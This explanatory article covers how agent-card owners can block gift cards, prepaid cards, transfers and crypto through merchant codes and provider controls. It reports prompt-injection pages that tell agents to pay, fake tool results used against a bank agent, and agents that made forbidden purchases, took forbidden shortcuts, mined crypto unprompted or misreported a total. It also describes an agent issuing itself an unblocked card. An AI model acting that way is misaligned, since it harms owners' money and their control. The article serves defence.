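# Blocking AI agents from buying gift cards, prepaid cards and money transfers

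## How card payments work and why stored value outlasts the agent's card

An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as browsing websites, filling in forms, running code and, increasingly, buying things. Its owner can let it make purchases by giving it an agent card, a card number (usually a virtual one) with limits that the owner sets. The card only gives the agent permission to spend. The agent doesn't hold the unspent money, and the owner can lower the limit or cancel the card at any time.

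Some purchases convert that permission into value that lasts longer. If the agent buys a gift card, it receives a code, and whoever holds the code can spend the balance. Cancelling the agent's card does not cancel the code. Much the same is true of prepaid cards, money transfers, money orders and cryptocurrency. All of these are cash equivalents, which a buyer can spend, transfer or resell much like money.

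There are two main ways to stop an agent from buying gift cards, prepaid cards and money transfers. A category block declines payments to merchants in certain lines of business, which card systems identify by a four-digit merchant category code. A product block declines purchases of certain items, whoever the merchant is. Both blocks have to act before the payment goes through, so they can only use information that somebody in the payment chain has by then.

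### One payment, from checkout to clearing

An agent might order a $40 keyboard from an online electronics shop. The shop is the merchant, and it has the full order details, including the item, delivery address and total. At checkout the agent enters a card number, expiry date and security code, just as a person would.

The shop passes these details to its acquirer, the bank or processor that handles its card payments. When the shop signed up, the acquirer gave it a merchant category code for its main line of business. For each card payment, the acquirer sends on a short message with the card details, the amount, and the shop's name, location and code. The message normally doesn't identify the item bought, such as a keyboard.

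The request then goes to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard. The network uses the first digits of the card number to find the issuer, the bank or company that provides the card, and forwards the request to it. The network handles payments from many shops and banks, which helps it spot fraud, but it has as little detail about this particular payment as the acquirer does.

The issuer can see the account's limit, its past spending, any rules the owner has set and whether the owner has frozen the card. It approves or declines the payment and sends the answer back along the same path. This exchange is called authorization and usually finishes within seconds. An approval holds $40 of the agent's limit, but no money has moved yet.

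Money moves after clearing, often a day or more later. The shop submits a final record of the sale through its acquirer, the issuer posts the charge to the owner's account, and the banks settle up among themselves. Some clearing records do list the items in the purchase, too late to prevent it. (American Express often acts as network and issuer at once, which shortens the chain but leaves the order of events the same.)

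Newer payment tools for agents add a step before the usual payment process. With ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment tool, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, as The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes. The network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the merchant nor the agent sees the real card. Banks and networks evaluate the transaction as before. A token makes a stolen card number much less useful, but it has no effect on a gift card code that the payment has already bought.

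Card payments by agents are still rare in late 2026. In Mynavi News' *Visaに聞く「エージェンティックコマース」の現在地* (2026), the Visa executive Abhijeet Ramesh said that agents had begun to buy travel, groceries, food delivery and cheap electronics, among other things, over Visa's network, and that a person usually still gives the final approval. A November report from the Wall Street Journal, carried by Mint, also described the number of payments as small but likely to grow. It said that several large US banks allow them, while JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that hold a customer's card details. ChatGPT Wallet opened on November 13 to US subscribers of one paid plan, and OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set amounts, categories or periods, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases*. Vietnam Investment Review's *Visa expands Agentic Ready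 to help scale AI commerce in Asia-Pacific* reported that over 100 card issuers in ten Asia-Pacific markets have joined Visa's programme for preparing such payments. But just 6% of shoppers would let an agent make a purchase on its own, according to survey data in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Gives Bank Accounts a Bigger Role in AI Shopping* (2026). Businesses may allow this sooner, since financial technology firms already offer company cards for agents, with spending limits and merchant restrictions, according to PYMNTS.

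### Kinds of cash equivalent

Cash equivalents differ in how far they put money beyond the owner's control. A stored-value card is a card or code that holds prepaid money. It is closed-loop if only one retailer accepts it and open-loop if it works wherever a card network does. A money transfer sends funds to another person or account. Quasi-cash is the card networks' narrower term for purchases that convert directly to cash, such as money orders, foreign currency and cryptocurrency.

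| Type | Where the holder can spend it | Resale | Who can freeze it | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop gift card | One retailer or brand | Possible, usually at a discount | The gift card's issuer, while a balance remains | Uncommon; most sales are final |
| Open-loop prepaid card | Most places that take the network's cards | Seldom necessary | The prepaid card's own issuer | Uncommon for gift cards; reloadable accounts often pay out the balance on closure |
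| Money transfer | Anywhere, once the recipient has the money | Not applicable | The transfer company, until the recipient collects | Usually only before collection |
| Money order | The payee cashes or deposits it | Not applicable | The company that issued it, until someone cashes it | Often possible with the receipt, after a wait |
| Cryptocurrency | Wherever someone accepts it, or through an exchange for cash | Easy, at the market price | An exchange, for coins it holds; for most coins in a private wallet, nobody | None, unless the recipient sends it back |

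A closed-loop card is often the mildest case. A coffee chain's gift card, for example, is of little use to software. But a card for a large online marketplace buys electronics, and prepaid credit with a cloud provider buys computing time, which a program can use without reselling anything.

Gift card terms vary by brand, but they commonly treat the sale as final and make the buyer bear the loss of a code, as with lost cash. Some companies will still freeze and return what is left after a scam. The US Federal Trade Commission advises people who have paid a scammer with gift cards to contact the card company at once, with the card and the receipt, and ask for a refund. To do this, an owner needs to know the card number and reach the company before the balance is spent. US federal rules keep the money on a gift card valid for at least five years, so the owner can't rely on the code expiring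 first.

US consumers can cancel most international money transfers within 30 minutes of paying if the recipient has not yet received the money. An owner who doesn't read the agent's log until the next morning will miss this deadline.

### A $200 gift card on a $500 card

Suppose an agent has a card with a $500 limit. On Monday it buys a $200 gift card from a retailer's website. The issuer sees a $200 payment to a retailer, within the limit, and approves it. A few minutes later the retailer emails the gift card's code to an inbox the agent can read. On Tuesday the owner notices the purchase and cancels the agent's card.

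Cancellation protects the other $300, because the issuer declines new requests on that card number from Tuesday on. The owner still owes the $200. The issuer approved that charge on Monday, so the retailer can collect it even if clearing has not finished. The gift card code also keeps working, since the retailer's gift card system has its own record of balances that doesn't depend on whether the agent's card is still open. The agent can spend the $200, and so can anyone who has obtained the code from it.

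Even if the owner had cancelled the card two minutes after the code arrived, that would still have left $300 safe and $200 outside the card's controls. If the agent had bought $500 of gift cards, cancelling the card would not have protected any of the money.

Disposable card numbers don't solve the problem either. For some purchases by agents, Stripe, a payments company, uses a one-time virtual card with a limit equal to the purchase amount, according to Mint. Even with a limit this tight, a one-time card for exactly $200 can buy a $200 gift card, whose code will by design still work after the one-time card stops working.

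The owner's best option is probably to find the code. If it is in a mailbox or file that the owner controls, they can shut the agent out and spend the balance or load it into their own account. This recovers store credit rather than cash, but it is better than disputing the charge with the bank.

A customer who disputes an agent's purchase with the bank may lose. Several large banks, including Bank of America and Capital One, have warned customers that they may have to pay for a charge if they authorized an agent and it misunderstood them, according to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*. Some bank executives told the Wall Street Journal that they plan to treat an agent like a friend or relative the customer has given the card to. American Express has promised to protect eligible customers from charges caused by agent error, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you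 let them?*, though the service covers only specified agents. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* named American Express in November as the only card provider with such protection.

Visa's position is a little more generous than the banks' warnings suggest. Ramesh told Mynavi News that the existing rules for chargebacks, which reverse a card payment after a dispute, could handle an agent that buys shoes in the wrong colour. A gift card is a harder case because the retailer delivered what the agent ordered. Even a successful chargeback only determines who bears the $200 loss, and somebody can still spend the code unless the retailer voids it.

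### Why an agent might buy one

The best-documented explanation is an honest mistake. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees and tip, and then reported the wrong total. Fowler had not given it a card for the job, but it was logged in to a grocery delivery account that had one on file. OpenAI's safeguards required Operator to ask before any purchase, and the company acknowledged that Operator had failed to do so. In a larger mishap reported by CBS News, a startup founder asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at Davos, and it secured one for $30,000, which he could not afford.

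Neither agent bought a cash equivalent, but an agent that buys eggs could plausibly buy a gift card too. For example, a gift card would be a reasonable choice for an agent told to "sort out a present for Dana".

An agent may also buy stored value because a third party has tricked it. Some live websites already try to make agents pay. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake software documentation site with instructions, hidden from human readers, telling agents to buy a $3 developer licence by card or send a small amount of cryptocurrency. Zscaler, a security company, built an agent with payment tools and no spending limit, and ran it against the site with 26 different models. Four of them paid in the test, which used no real money. The scammer's cryptocurrency address had received payments, but they were larger than the site asked for, so they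 do not show that the site tricked an agent. Researchers at Forcepoint, another security company, found similar pages, including one with a complete PayPal transaction for agents to execute, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

The evidence of real losses is weaker. Payment executives told the Wall Street Journal that they were seeing more fraud with agent shopping, including cases where agents bought from fake stores that never delivered. Those agents were deceived with real money at stake, but the account comes from unnamed executives and includes no figures. PYMNTS's *Gift Card Loophole Gives Hackers a New Way to Cash Out* describes thieves using hijacked Claude accounts to buy gift subscriptions, but the thieves made those purchases themselves and didn't need to fool an agent.

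The most worrying possibility is that an agent buys stored value because its owner might cancel the card, though there is no known case of this. The concern comes from instrumental convergence, the argument in AI safety that money and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so an agent with almost any goal has some reason to acquire and keep them.

The argument has limited experimental support. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven simulated workplace tasks, for a total of 1,680 runs. Each task had an approved route and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. In one task, the agent had to stop a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Overall, the models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%, including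 some in which the rules allowed it. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference, but blocking the approved route raised the count from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users. The agents were mostly trying to finish the assigned job. This suggests that an agent could put stored value out of its owner's reach without trying to escape control. For example, an agent that has to keep a server running over the weekend on a card that expires on Friday might buy prepaid credit on Thursday. The owner would then be unable to get the money back.

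*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on training a coding agent, describes an incident that happened outside any such test. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The agent had diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency without being told to. This is fairly close to turning a resource the owner controls into one the owner may not control, but it does not show that the agent was trying to keep anything from its owner.

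One small experiment offers some evidence in the other direction. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues offered eleven agents a $5 prepaid card to spend however they liked. None bought anything for itself; seven refused, one stalled and three chose to donate to charity. The paper was written for a humorous venue, and eleven trials with $5 are weak evidence of how an agent would behave with a real budget and a deadline.

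How well a block works depends partly on why the agent is trying to buy the card. An agent that chose a gift card by mistake will probably drop the idea when the payment fails, but one that is following a scammer's instructions, or sees no other way to finish its task, may well try another shop. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed 83 confirmed shortcuts and found that the agent had tried the approved route first in 74 of them. In a small follow-up, they blocked that route again, and the Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. Giving the agent an approved way to report the obstacle cut this to 4 of 18. An owner who blocks gift cards should therefore probably also tell the agent where to report a declined payment.

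## The merchant codes for gift cards, prepaid cards and money transfers

A category block can stop a gift card purchase only if the seller's merchant category code is on the blocked list. The purchases it catches therefore depend largely on how acquirers assign codes to sellers.

### How an acquirer chooses a code

The international standard ISO 18245 defines the code values but does not require anyone to use them (ISO, 2023). The card networks require their use through their own rules. Visa's *Merchant Data Standards Manual* (Visa, 2025) requires acquirers to give each merchant the correct code and lets Visa demand corrections. A web copy of the October 2025 edition has the same rules on primary business and quasi-cash as the April edition.

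The basic test for assigning a code is the merchant's primary business, measured by annual sales. A merchant with several lines of business can use the code of its best-selling line for everything, or a separate code for each line. One of Visa's examples is a shop that sells books, stationery, newspapers and music CDs. Books make up most of its sales, so its code is 5942, for bookstores. If a customer buys only a CD there, the issuer still sees a payment to a bookstore.

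Sometimes a merchant must use more than one code. A coffee shop inside a supermarket needs its own code if it has its own area, name and tills. Websites can count as separate outlets too. An online shop that sells mostly shoes and some luggage on one site can process every sale as a shoe store, but it must use two codes if it sells them through two linked sites, each with its own checkout.

Codes can also go out of date as a business changes. In another of Visa's examples, a beauty salon opens a day spa, which begins to earn more than the hairdressing. The merchant then has to switch to the spa code, or keep the salon code for hairdressing and process spa sales separately. Visa strongly recommends that acquirers review codes periodically, but because this is only a recommendation, some outdated codes may remain in use.

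Some codes don't show what a merchant sells. A catalogue merchant with no physical shops uses 5964 whatever its goods are. Many small businesses have no direct relationship with an acquirer and take cards through a payment facilitator, a company that handles payments for many merchants. The facilitator has to assess each business and choose its code.

### The codes for cash equivalents

The table compares the scope of each code in Visa's April 2025 manual and in Mastercard's *Quick Reference Booklet* (2024). "Bank" includes savings institutions and credit unions.

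| Code | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| 4829 | Money transfers, including wires, remittances and person-to-person payments; also some bill-payment companies | Money transfers |
| 6010 | Cash over the counter at a bank | Cash over the counter at a bank; also face-to-face deposits and purchases of money orders, foreign currency, travellers cheques, precious metals or savings bonds there |
| 6011 | Cash from an ATM | Cash from an ATM |
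| 6012 | Goods and services from a bank, including money orders, foreign currency, cryptocurrency, and buying or reloading a stored-value card; also loan repayments | Goods and services from a bank, such as cheques and financial advice |
| 6050 | Not listed | Quasi-cash from a bank: money orders, foreign currency, travellers cheques, precious metals and savings bonds; also some debt payments |
| 6051 | Money orders, foreign currency, cryptocurrency, travellers cheques and account funding from a non-bank, but not stored-value loads; also debt repayments | Money orders, foreign currency, travellers cheques and deposit-account funding from a non-bank; cryptocurrency; also some debt payments |
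| 6211 | Brokers and dealers in securities, commodities and funds | Brokers and dealers in securities, commodities and funds |
| 6529, 6530, 6531 | Not listed | Not listed |
| 6532, 6533 | Not listed | Payments into a card account from a bank (6532) or merchant (6533), only for loads through Mastercard's rePower service and a few other uses |
| 6534, 6535 | Not listed | Not listed |
| 6536, 6537 | Not listed | Transfers into a card account through Mastercard's MoneySend service, within a country (6536) or between countries (6537) |
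| 6538 | Not listed | Card payments that fund a MoneySend transfer |
| 6540 | Sales and reloads of stored-value cards and accounts by non-banks whose primary business this is | Funding transactions |

Visa uses 6540 as its main code for businesses that sell stored value, while Mastercard uses it for funding transactions and doesn't mention gift cards in its definition. Blocking 6540 may therefore stop different purchases on a Visa agent card than on a Mastercard one.

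Mastercard's codes also differ in the direction the money moves. Codes 6532, 6533, 6536 and 6537 cover money going into a card account, so blocking them on an agent's card would mainly stop the card from receiving money, which is seldom the owner's concern. To stop the agent from sending money out, the owner needs to block 4829, 6538 and 6540.

Blocking these codes can also stop legitimate payments. Both 6012 and 6051 cover loan repayments on Visa, and 4829 includes some companies that pay bills on a customer's behalf. An agent that orders office supplies probably doesn't need any of the three codes, but one that manages a household's bills may need some of them.

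The table also leaves out some purchases that hold value well. Gold from a bank can fall under Mastercard's 6050, but gold coins from a coin dealer would normally fall under 5972, the code for stamp and coin stores. Visa puts prepaid calling cards under 4814, along with ordinary phone service. Neither 5972 nor 4814 would be an obvious code to include in a block on cash equivalents.

### Old codes and conflicting lists

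An owner who looks up these codes online may first find a bank's list, which may not match the networks' definitions. EastWest Bank's *Quasi-Cash Merchant Category List* reverses Mastercard's two quasi-cash codes, assigning 6050 to merchants and 6051 to financial institutions. It also includes 6530, 6531, 6534 and 6535, which aren't in Mastercard's booklet. Trading 212, an investment company that issues cards, lists 6529 and 6530 as codes for stored-value cards in *Payments to financial institutions*, but neither is in the booklet.

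Mastercard may have dropped some of these codes. According to Citi's *Merchant Category Codes*, the card brands often add, remove and change codes, and not every brand recognises every code. Citi's list also labels codes that are still on the systems of TSYS, a payment processor, but that the brands may no longer support.

A wrong label can do more damage than a dead code, which is harmless on a block list because no merchant uses it. Suppose an owner wants to stop cryptocurrency purchases from online exchanges and blocks only the code that EastWest Bank labels "Quasi-Cash – Merchant". That code is 6050, but Mastercard puts cryptocurrency under 6051, so the purchases would still go through.

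Some lists also define "quasi-cash" more broadly than others. EastWest Bank includes taxes, court costs, government fines and payments to political organisations. Those payments rarely give the payer anything to spend, so if an owner copies the whole list, the extra entries may stop an agent from paying a parking fine but make stored value no harder to buy.

### A money order and a gift card from the same shop

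Visa makes an exception to the primary-business rule for quasi-cash. A merchant that sells it must use 6051 or 6012 for those sales, even if they are a sideline, and the appropriate code for everything else. Stored value has no such exception. Code 6540 is for merchants whose primary business is selling or reloading stored-value cards and accounts. (Online gambling merchants face a stricter rule, which applies the gambling code to everything they sell.)

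A hypothetical convenience store takes orders through its website. Each year it sells $900,000 of food and drink, $60,000 of money orders and $40,000 of gift cards. Its main code is 5499, which covers convenience stores. An agent places separate orders there for an $8 sandwich, a $200 money order and a $200 gift card. The agent's owner has blocked codes 4829, 6012, 6051 and 6540.

The sandwich and the gift card both carry merchant code 5499, so the issuer approves both. The money order carries 6051, which the owner has blocked, so the issuer declines it. The owner could also block 5499, but then the agent couldn't buy lunch there.

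The store can't use 6051 for its gift cards, because that code excludes stored-value loads. Visa lets a merchant and its acquirer agree on an extra code for a separate line of business. But a store that makes 4% of its sales from gift cards doesn't fit the description of 6540 very well, and no rule requires it to seek that code.

The result changes with the seller:

| Seller | Money order | Gift card or prepaid card |
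|---|---|---|
| Convenience store | 6051 | 5499 |
| Bank | 6012 | 6012 |
| Business that mainly sells gift cards | 6051 | 6540 |

The convenience store could move from the first row to the third if it sold its gift cards on a separate website with its own checkout. That site would count as a separate outlet, with stored value as its primary business. The company could then sell the same card under 6540, and the owner's block would stop the purchase.

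On a Mastercard agent card, the convenience store's money order would also carry code 6051. A bank's money order would carry 6010 at the counter, or 6050 if the agent bought it online. Mastercard's booklet has no equivalent of Visa's code for stored-value specialists, so a gift card sale would normally carry the seller's ordinary retail code.

The manual doesn't give a reason for treating quasi-cash and stored value differently. A likely one is that many issuers charge quasi-cash purchases as cash advances, with extra fees and immediate interest, so they need to recognise every one. A coffee chain's gift card is much less like cash than a money order. But open-loop prepaid cards work almost anywhere, so this reasoning is weaker for them, and the convenience store can sell them under code 5499 too.

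### Why blocking gift shops does not block gift cards

Code 5947 covers shops that sell greeting cards, gifts, novelties, balloons, souvenirs, holiday decorations, wrapping paper, photo albums and a few office supplies. An owner who searches a list of codes for "gift card" will probably find it first, and could easily misread Visa's title, "Gift, Card, Novelty and Souvenir Shops", as referring to gift cards. Mastercard's title, "Card, Gift, Novelty, and Souvenir Shops", is clearer, and its description is nearly identical to Visa's. Neither description mentions stored value.

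Blocking 5947 would therefore stop an agent from ordering balloons and a birthday card for an office party, but not from buying a $200 gift card at a supermarket (code 5411) or a department store (5311). It would prevent a gift card purchase only if a gift shop sold the card, or if an acquirer had given a gift card seller the wrong code.

That may still be a small benefit on a card that isn't meant for gift shops, such as one for cloud software. But the owner may see "gift" and "card" on the block list and wrongly assume that gift card purchases are blocked. On a Visa card, 6540 and 6012 are much better codes to block first, although neither would stop the supermarket sale.

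### Labels on the payment itself

Networks also have labels that describe the transaction rather than the merchant. These may be more useful because they can differ between two sales by the same business, and the issuer can check them before it approves the payment.

For cryptocurrency, Visa requires two such labels in the authorization request, the quasi-cash indicator and special condition indicator 7. Indicator 7 must also appear in the clearing record. The labels help because cryptocurrency purchases don't all have the same merchant code. Visa's manual allows 4829, 6012, 6051 or 6540 for purchases of non-government currencies, depending on the case. An owner who blocks only 6051 could miss a bank's cryptocurrency sale under 6012, but an issuer that declines every payment with indicator 7 would stop cryptocurrency sales under either code.

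The merchant code is even less informative when cryptocurrency is only a step in the purchase. Suppose an agent buys a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique digital item that its holder can often resell, from a site that prices its goods in cryptocurrency. A ramp provider, a company that converts ordinary money into cryptocurrency or back, charges the agent's card and sends cryptocurrency to the site. The payment's code is then based on the type of item or the site's main business, not the conversion, so the payment could look like a purchase of digital art. Visa has a separate indicator, 4, for NFT purchases, so the issuer can still recognise the sale if the ramp provider labelled it correctly.

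Mastercard uses a one-letter transaction category code alongside the merchant code. Both of its quasi-cash codes, 6050 and 6051, use the letter U, while ordinary retail sales use R in person and T at a distance. The funding codes, 6538 and 6540, also use R and T. The letter therefore helps to distinguish quasi-cash from ordinary retail purchases, but it can't distinguish a transfer from a retail purchase.

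"Account funding transaction" is the broadest of these labels. It means a card payment that moves money into an account, wallet or prepaid card, or to another person, rather than paying a merchant for goods or services. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release*, a notice to merchants about new network fees, lists wallet top-ups, prepaid card loads, remittances and payments into financial accounts as examples on Visa's network.

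Visa requires some merchants to use this label. Engler's *6540*, a guide from the payment company NomuPay, lists merchants with codes 4829, 6012, 6051, 6211 and 6540. The requirement depends on what the payment is for, and applies only if the merchant's acquirer has expressly said so. Acquirers follow different timelines, so two merchants with the same code may not both be using the label yet.

A merchant that does use it has to send more information than in a normal sale. NomuPay's version requires:

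- a processing code that marks the payment as funding
- the sender's name and address, plus a date of birth if the card comes from another country
- the recipient's name
- a two-letter purpose code, such as TU for a prepaid card top-up or FT for a transfer of funds.

According to Engler, a payment may fail if any of the mandatory fields is missing.

This information could make a block more precise. A bank can use code 6012 for a loan repayment or a prepaid card top-up, so blocking the code stops both. An issuer that declines account funding transactions could stop the top-up and let an ordinary loan repayment through. If the issuer also receives the recipient's name, it could in principle allow transfers to the owner's own accounts and decline the rest. That would suit an agent that needs to keep a business account topped up but has no reason to transfer money to anyone else.

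The label is much less useful for gift cards. The convenience store's code, 5499, isn't one of the five in NomuPay's guide, so a gift card sale there would most likely go through as an ordinary purchase. Even for a specialist seller under code 6540, the guide's two purposes are top-ups and transfers, and a one-time gift card with a fixed balance doesn't clearly fit either.

### Payments that carry no merchant code

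These codes and labels apply only to card payments. If an agent sends a bank transfer from its owner's account, the money moves between banks with no acquirer and no merchant category code. An owner can block every code in the table and still lose $200 this way. Any limit on such transfers has to be set on the bank account itself, for example by requiring the owner to approve each new recipient.

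Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies that aim to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar, and they raise the same problem. If an agent buys stablecoins with its card, the purchase should carry a code such as 6051 and Visa's cryptocurrency labels, so the issuer can decline it. But if the owner has given the agent a wallet that already contains stablecoins, the agent can send them to another wallet or use them to buy a gift card from a shop that accepts them, without involving a card issuer.

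## How category blocks are set and enforced on agent cards

The owner of an agent card writes the list of blocked merchant codes, or accepts one from the card provider, before the agent spends anything.

### From the owner's rules to the issuer's reply

Suppose a company wants an agent to buy its office supplies. It could use Stripe, which lets businesses issue cards. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* explains that the company creates a virtual card and sets rules on how much the agent can spend, how often, and at which kinds of merchant. Stripe stores these rules with the card, separately from the agent's instructions.

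The agent then needs the card details. Some products let it fetch the number, expiry date and security code itself, while others have it request a new card for each purchase. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, generates a single-use number for one merchant, with a maximum amount, according to its *Agent cards*.

The agent enters the card details at checkout, and the shop requests authorization. In Stripe's example, the request includes the amount ($99), the merchant's name (Acme Supplies), its city and country, and category code 5045 for computer equipment, but it doesn't list the items.

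Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* sets out what happens next:

1. Stripe checks that there is enough money, that the card is active and that the owner's rules allow the payment. If the merchant's code is blocked, Stripe declines the payment at this point.
2. If the payment passes and the owner has connected a server of their own, Stripe sends it the details. The server has two seconds to approve or decline, after which Stripe uses a default that the owner chose earlier.
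3. Stripe sends the answer back to the card network.

An owner without a server gets only the first check, and Stripe approves whatever passes it.

The owner's server can apply a narrower rule than a category block. For example, the owner can attach a supplier's name to the card, and the server can decline every other merchant, including those with the same category code. But the server gets the same information about the purchase as Stripe, which doesn't show whether Acme Supplies is selling the agent a keyboard or a gift card.

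The block can also fail if Stripe times out or has an error when it replies. For customers who have their own range of card numbers and have set up this backup service, the card network may then approve or decline the payment instead, using settings made in advance. The network's approval counts even if Stripe declined the payment, so purchases in a blocked category can go through unless the backup settings block them too.

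### Why persuading the model does not lift the block

Telling an agent never to buy gift cards works only while the model follows the instruction, and a scammer's web page may persuade it not to. The issuer compares the code in the payment request with a list and never sees the agent's conversation. Even if a scammer convinces the agent that a $200 money transfer is urgent and approved, the issuer will decline it when the transfer company's code is blocked.

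A category block works only if the agent cannot change the rules or issue itself a new card. Stripe lets some customers' agents create cardholders and cards through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside tools. An agent with this access might respond to a declined payment by creating a card without the block. The owner should probably not give that access to an agent that also shops.

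Mercury, a financial technology company for businesses, has stricter limits. According to its *Agent cards*, only a person can create an agent card, raise its limit or unfreeze it, and customers can't turn these protections off. An agent can create ordinary virtual cards through Mercury's software interface, but it can't retrieve their numbers, so it can't use them at a checkout.

In the process Ramp describes, the agent requests a card and proposes its own spending limit and allowed categories, and the issuer checks the request against the company's policies. An agent trying to buy gift cards could request a card that allows them, so the policies have to be strict enough to reject that request.

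A block also applies only to the card it is set on. If the owner's personal card is saved in the browser the agent uses, the agent could pay with that card instead.

### What two payment benchmarks measured

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tests how much an outside check helps when people try to manipulate an agent. In a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, participants tried to talk an agent at a simulated bank into sending money where it shouldn't. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of these attacks on 14 models. In one version, the bank carried out every transfer the model requested, and in the other, a separate program first checked the transfer against fixed rules.

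The main comparison covers three set-ups that allowed transfers to one or three approved recipients, up to a maximum amount. Money went to an unapproved recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. The program did not simply refuse every payment, since 25,370 of the runs with the check included a successful one.

In 112 of the 140 failures, the attackers had pasted in a fake result from the bank's verification tool that appeared to confirm the recipient. Seven models accepted the fake result when they received the full series of messages. It didn't affect the outside check, because the recipient still wasn't on the approved list.

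The 140 failures came from just 24 of the contest's sessions, and 67 of them came from one session. Every request came from an attack, so the benchmark doesn't show how often the check would obstruct legitimate payments. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, but others can recompute the main results from the released data.

The benchmark supports putting the check outside the model, but it didn't test merchant categories or products. A recipient list is also more precise than a category block, because it identifies who gets the money, while a merchant code gives only the seller's line of business.

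*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested the models' own judgement. It gave 12 models 80 tasks each, which involved using a small budget to buy data from simulated sellers, some of whom tried to overcharge. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed. Agents paid in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked them to pay again for data they had already bought.

Results varied widely between models. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks, while GPT-6 Luna passed 36. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it encountered, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Chen and colleagues, who work for a company that runs a gateway to AI models, recommend basing a model's spending authority on its measured performance.

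That is sensible advice, but the benchmark had no category or product rules either, so it doesn't show how often a good model would buy a gift card. The agents paid in a stablecoin, so there was no card issuer or merchant code.

### What card providers restrict

Some providers publish the codes they block. Ramp's *Limits & restrictions* listed 13 for agent cards in July 2026. They include 6012 and 6051, which cover many quasi-cash purchases, 6211 for securities dealers and 7995 for gambling. The list doesn't include 4829, the code for money transfers, or 6540, Visa's code for businesses that mainly sell stored value. It also includes pharmacies, cigar shops, dating services and telemarketers, so it seems to be a general list of risky merchants rather than an attempt to cover cash equivalents.

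Ramp may still decline a money transfer. Its developer guide describes the list as what is "blocked at the network level" and tells customers to contact support about other declines. The agent also has to follow the company's own spending limits, merchant rules and approvals, according to Ramp's *Payments*. An owner unsure whether a money transfer would go through could ask Ramp or try a small one.

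Veem, a business payments company, published a much broader list of blocked categories for its virtual cards, which were not specifically for agents. In November 2026 the list had 22 codes under financial services and cash-like transactions, including 4829 and 6540. Veem also blocks pawn shops and stamp and coin stores, so it would stop an agent from buying gold coins from most coin dealers. It doesn't list supermarkets or department stores, which can sell gift cards.

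Stripe lets the customer choose the categories. Under the defaults in Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a new card has a limit of $500 a day if the customer sets none, and each payment has a limit of $10,000. Customers can ask Stripe to remove these limits.

Link, Stripe's consumer wallet, relies on a person's approval instead. The agent requests an amount for a particular seller, the user approves it with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey, and the agent receives a one-time card. According to Link, the approval covers only the amount, and the user is responsible even if the agent buys a different product. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* shows that the agent also writes the description the user reads. A user who approves $200 for printer ink could therefore end up with a $200 gift card. Link plans to let users choose when an agent can act without further approval, according to Hill's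 *Giving agents the ability to pay*.

| Provider | Published category restrictions | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp, July 2026 | 13 codes, including 6012, 6051, 6211 and 7995, but not 4829 or 6540 | Single-use card for one merchant and a maximum amount |
| Mercury, August 2026 | None | Daily, weekly or monthly cap that only a person can change |
| Veem, November 2026 | 4829, 6010–6012, 6050, 6051, 6211, 6529–6538, 6540, 7995 and others | None published with the list |
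| Stripe, November 2026 | The customer chooses | Caps per payment or period; optional check by the customer's server |
| Link, November 2026 | "Certain categories" may be restricted, with no list | A person approves the amount of each purchase |

Any of these providers may have fraud checks or other restrictions that they don't publish, so the table is a poor guide to which card is safest overall. It does show that an owner can't assume an agent card blocks money transfers or stored value by default.

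### Category blocks and allowlists

Stripe's customers can also set a category allowlist, which declines payments to any merchant whose code isn't listed. Stripe gives the example of a travel agent's card that works only at airlines and hotels.

Suppose the office-supplies agent has a card on Visa's network and tries to make four payments of $100 each. One version of the card blocks codes 4829, 6012, 6051 and 6540. The other allows only 5943, the code for stationery and office supply shops.

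| Payment | Code | Category block | Category allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money-transfer service | 4829 | Declined | Declined |
| Prepaid card website | 6540 | Declined | Declined |
| Supermarket | 5411 | Approved | Declined |
| Stationery shop | 5943 | Approved | Approved |

The issuer can't tell whether the supermarket payment is for coffee or a gift card, so the block approves it and the allowlist declines it in either case. True Link's prepaid card, which lets an administrator control another person's spending, has the same limit. True Link's *Managing Merchandise Purchases at a Merchant* says the company can't block gift cards sold by a retailer, and suggests asking the cardholder for itemised receipts.

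The allowlist doesn't prevent every gift card purchase either. If the stationery shop on the list sells gift cards, the agent can buy one there. But the allowlist leaves the agent far fewer places to buy them.

Ramp's published list contains none of the four codes in the table, so on its own it would not stop any of these payments.

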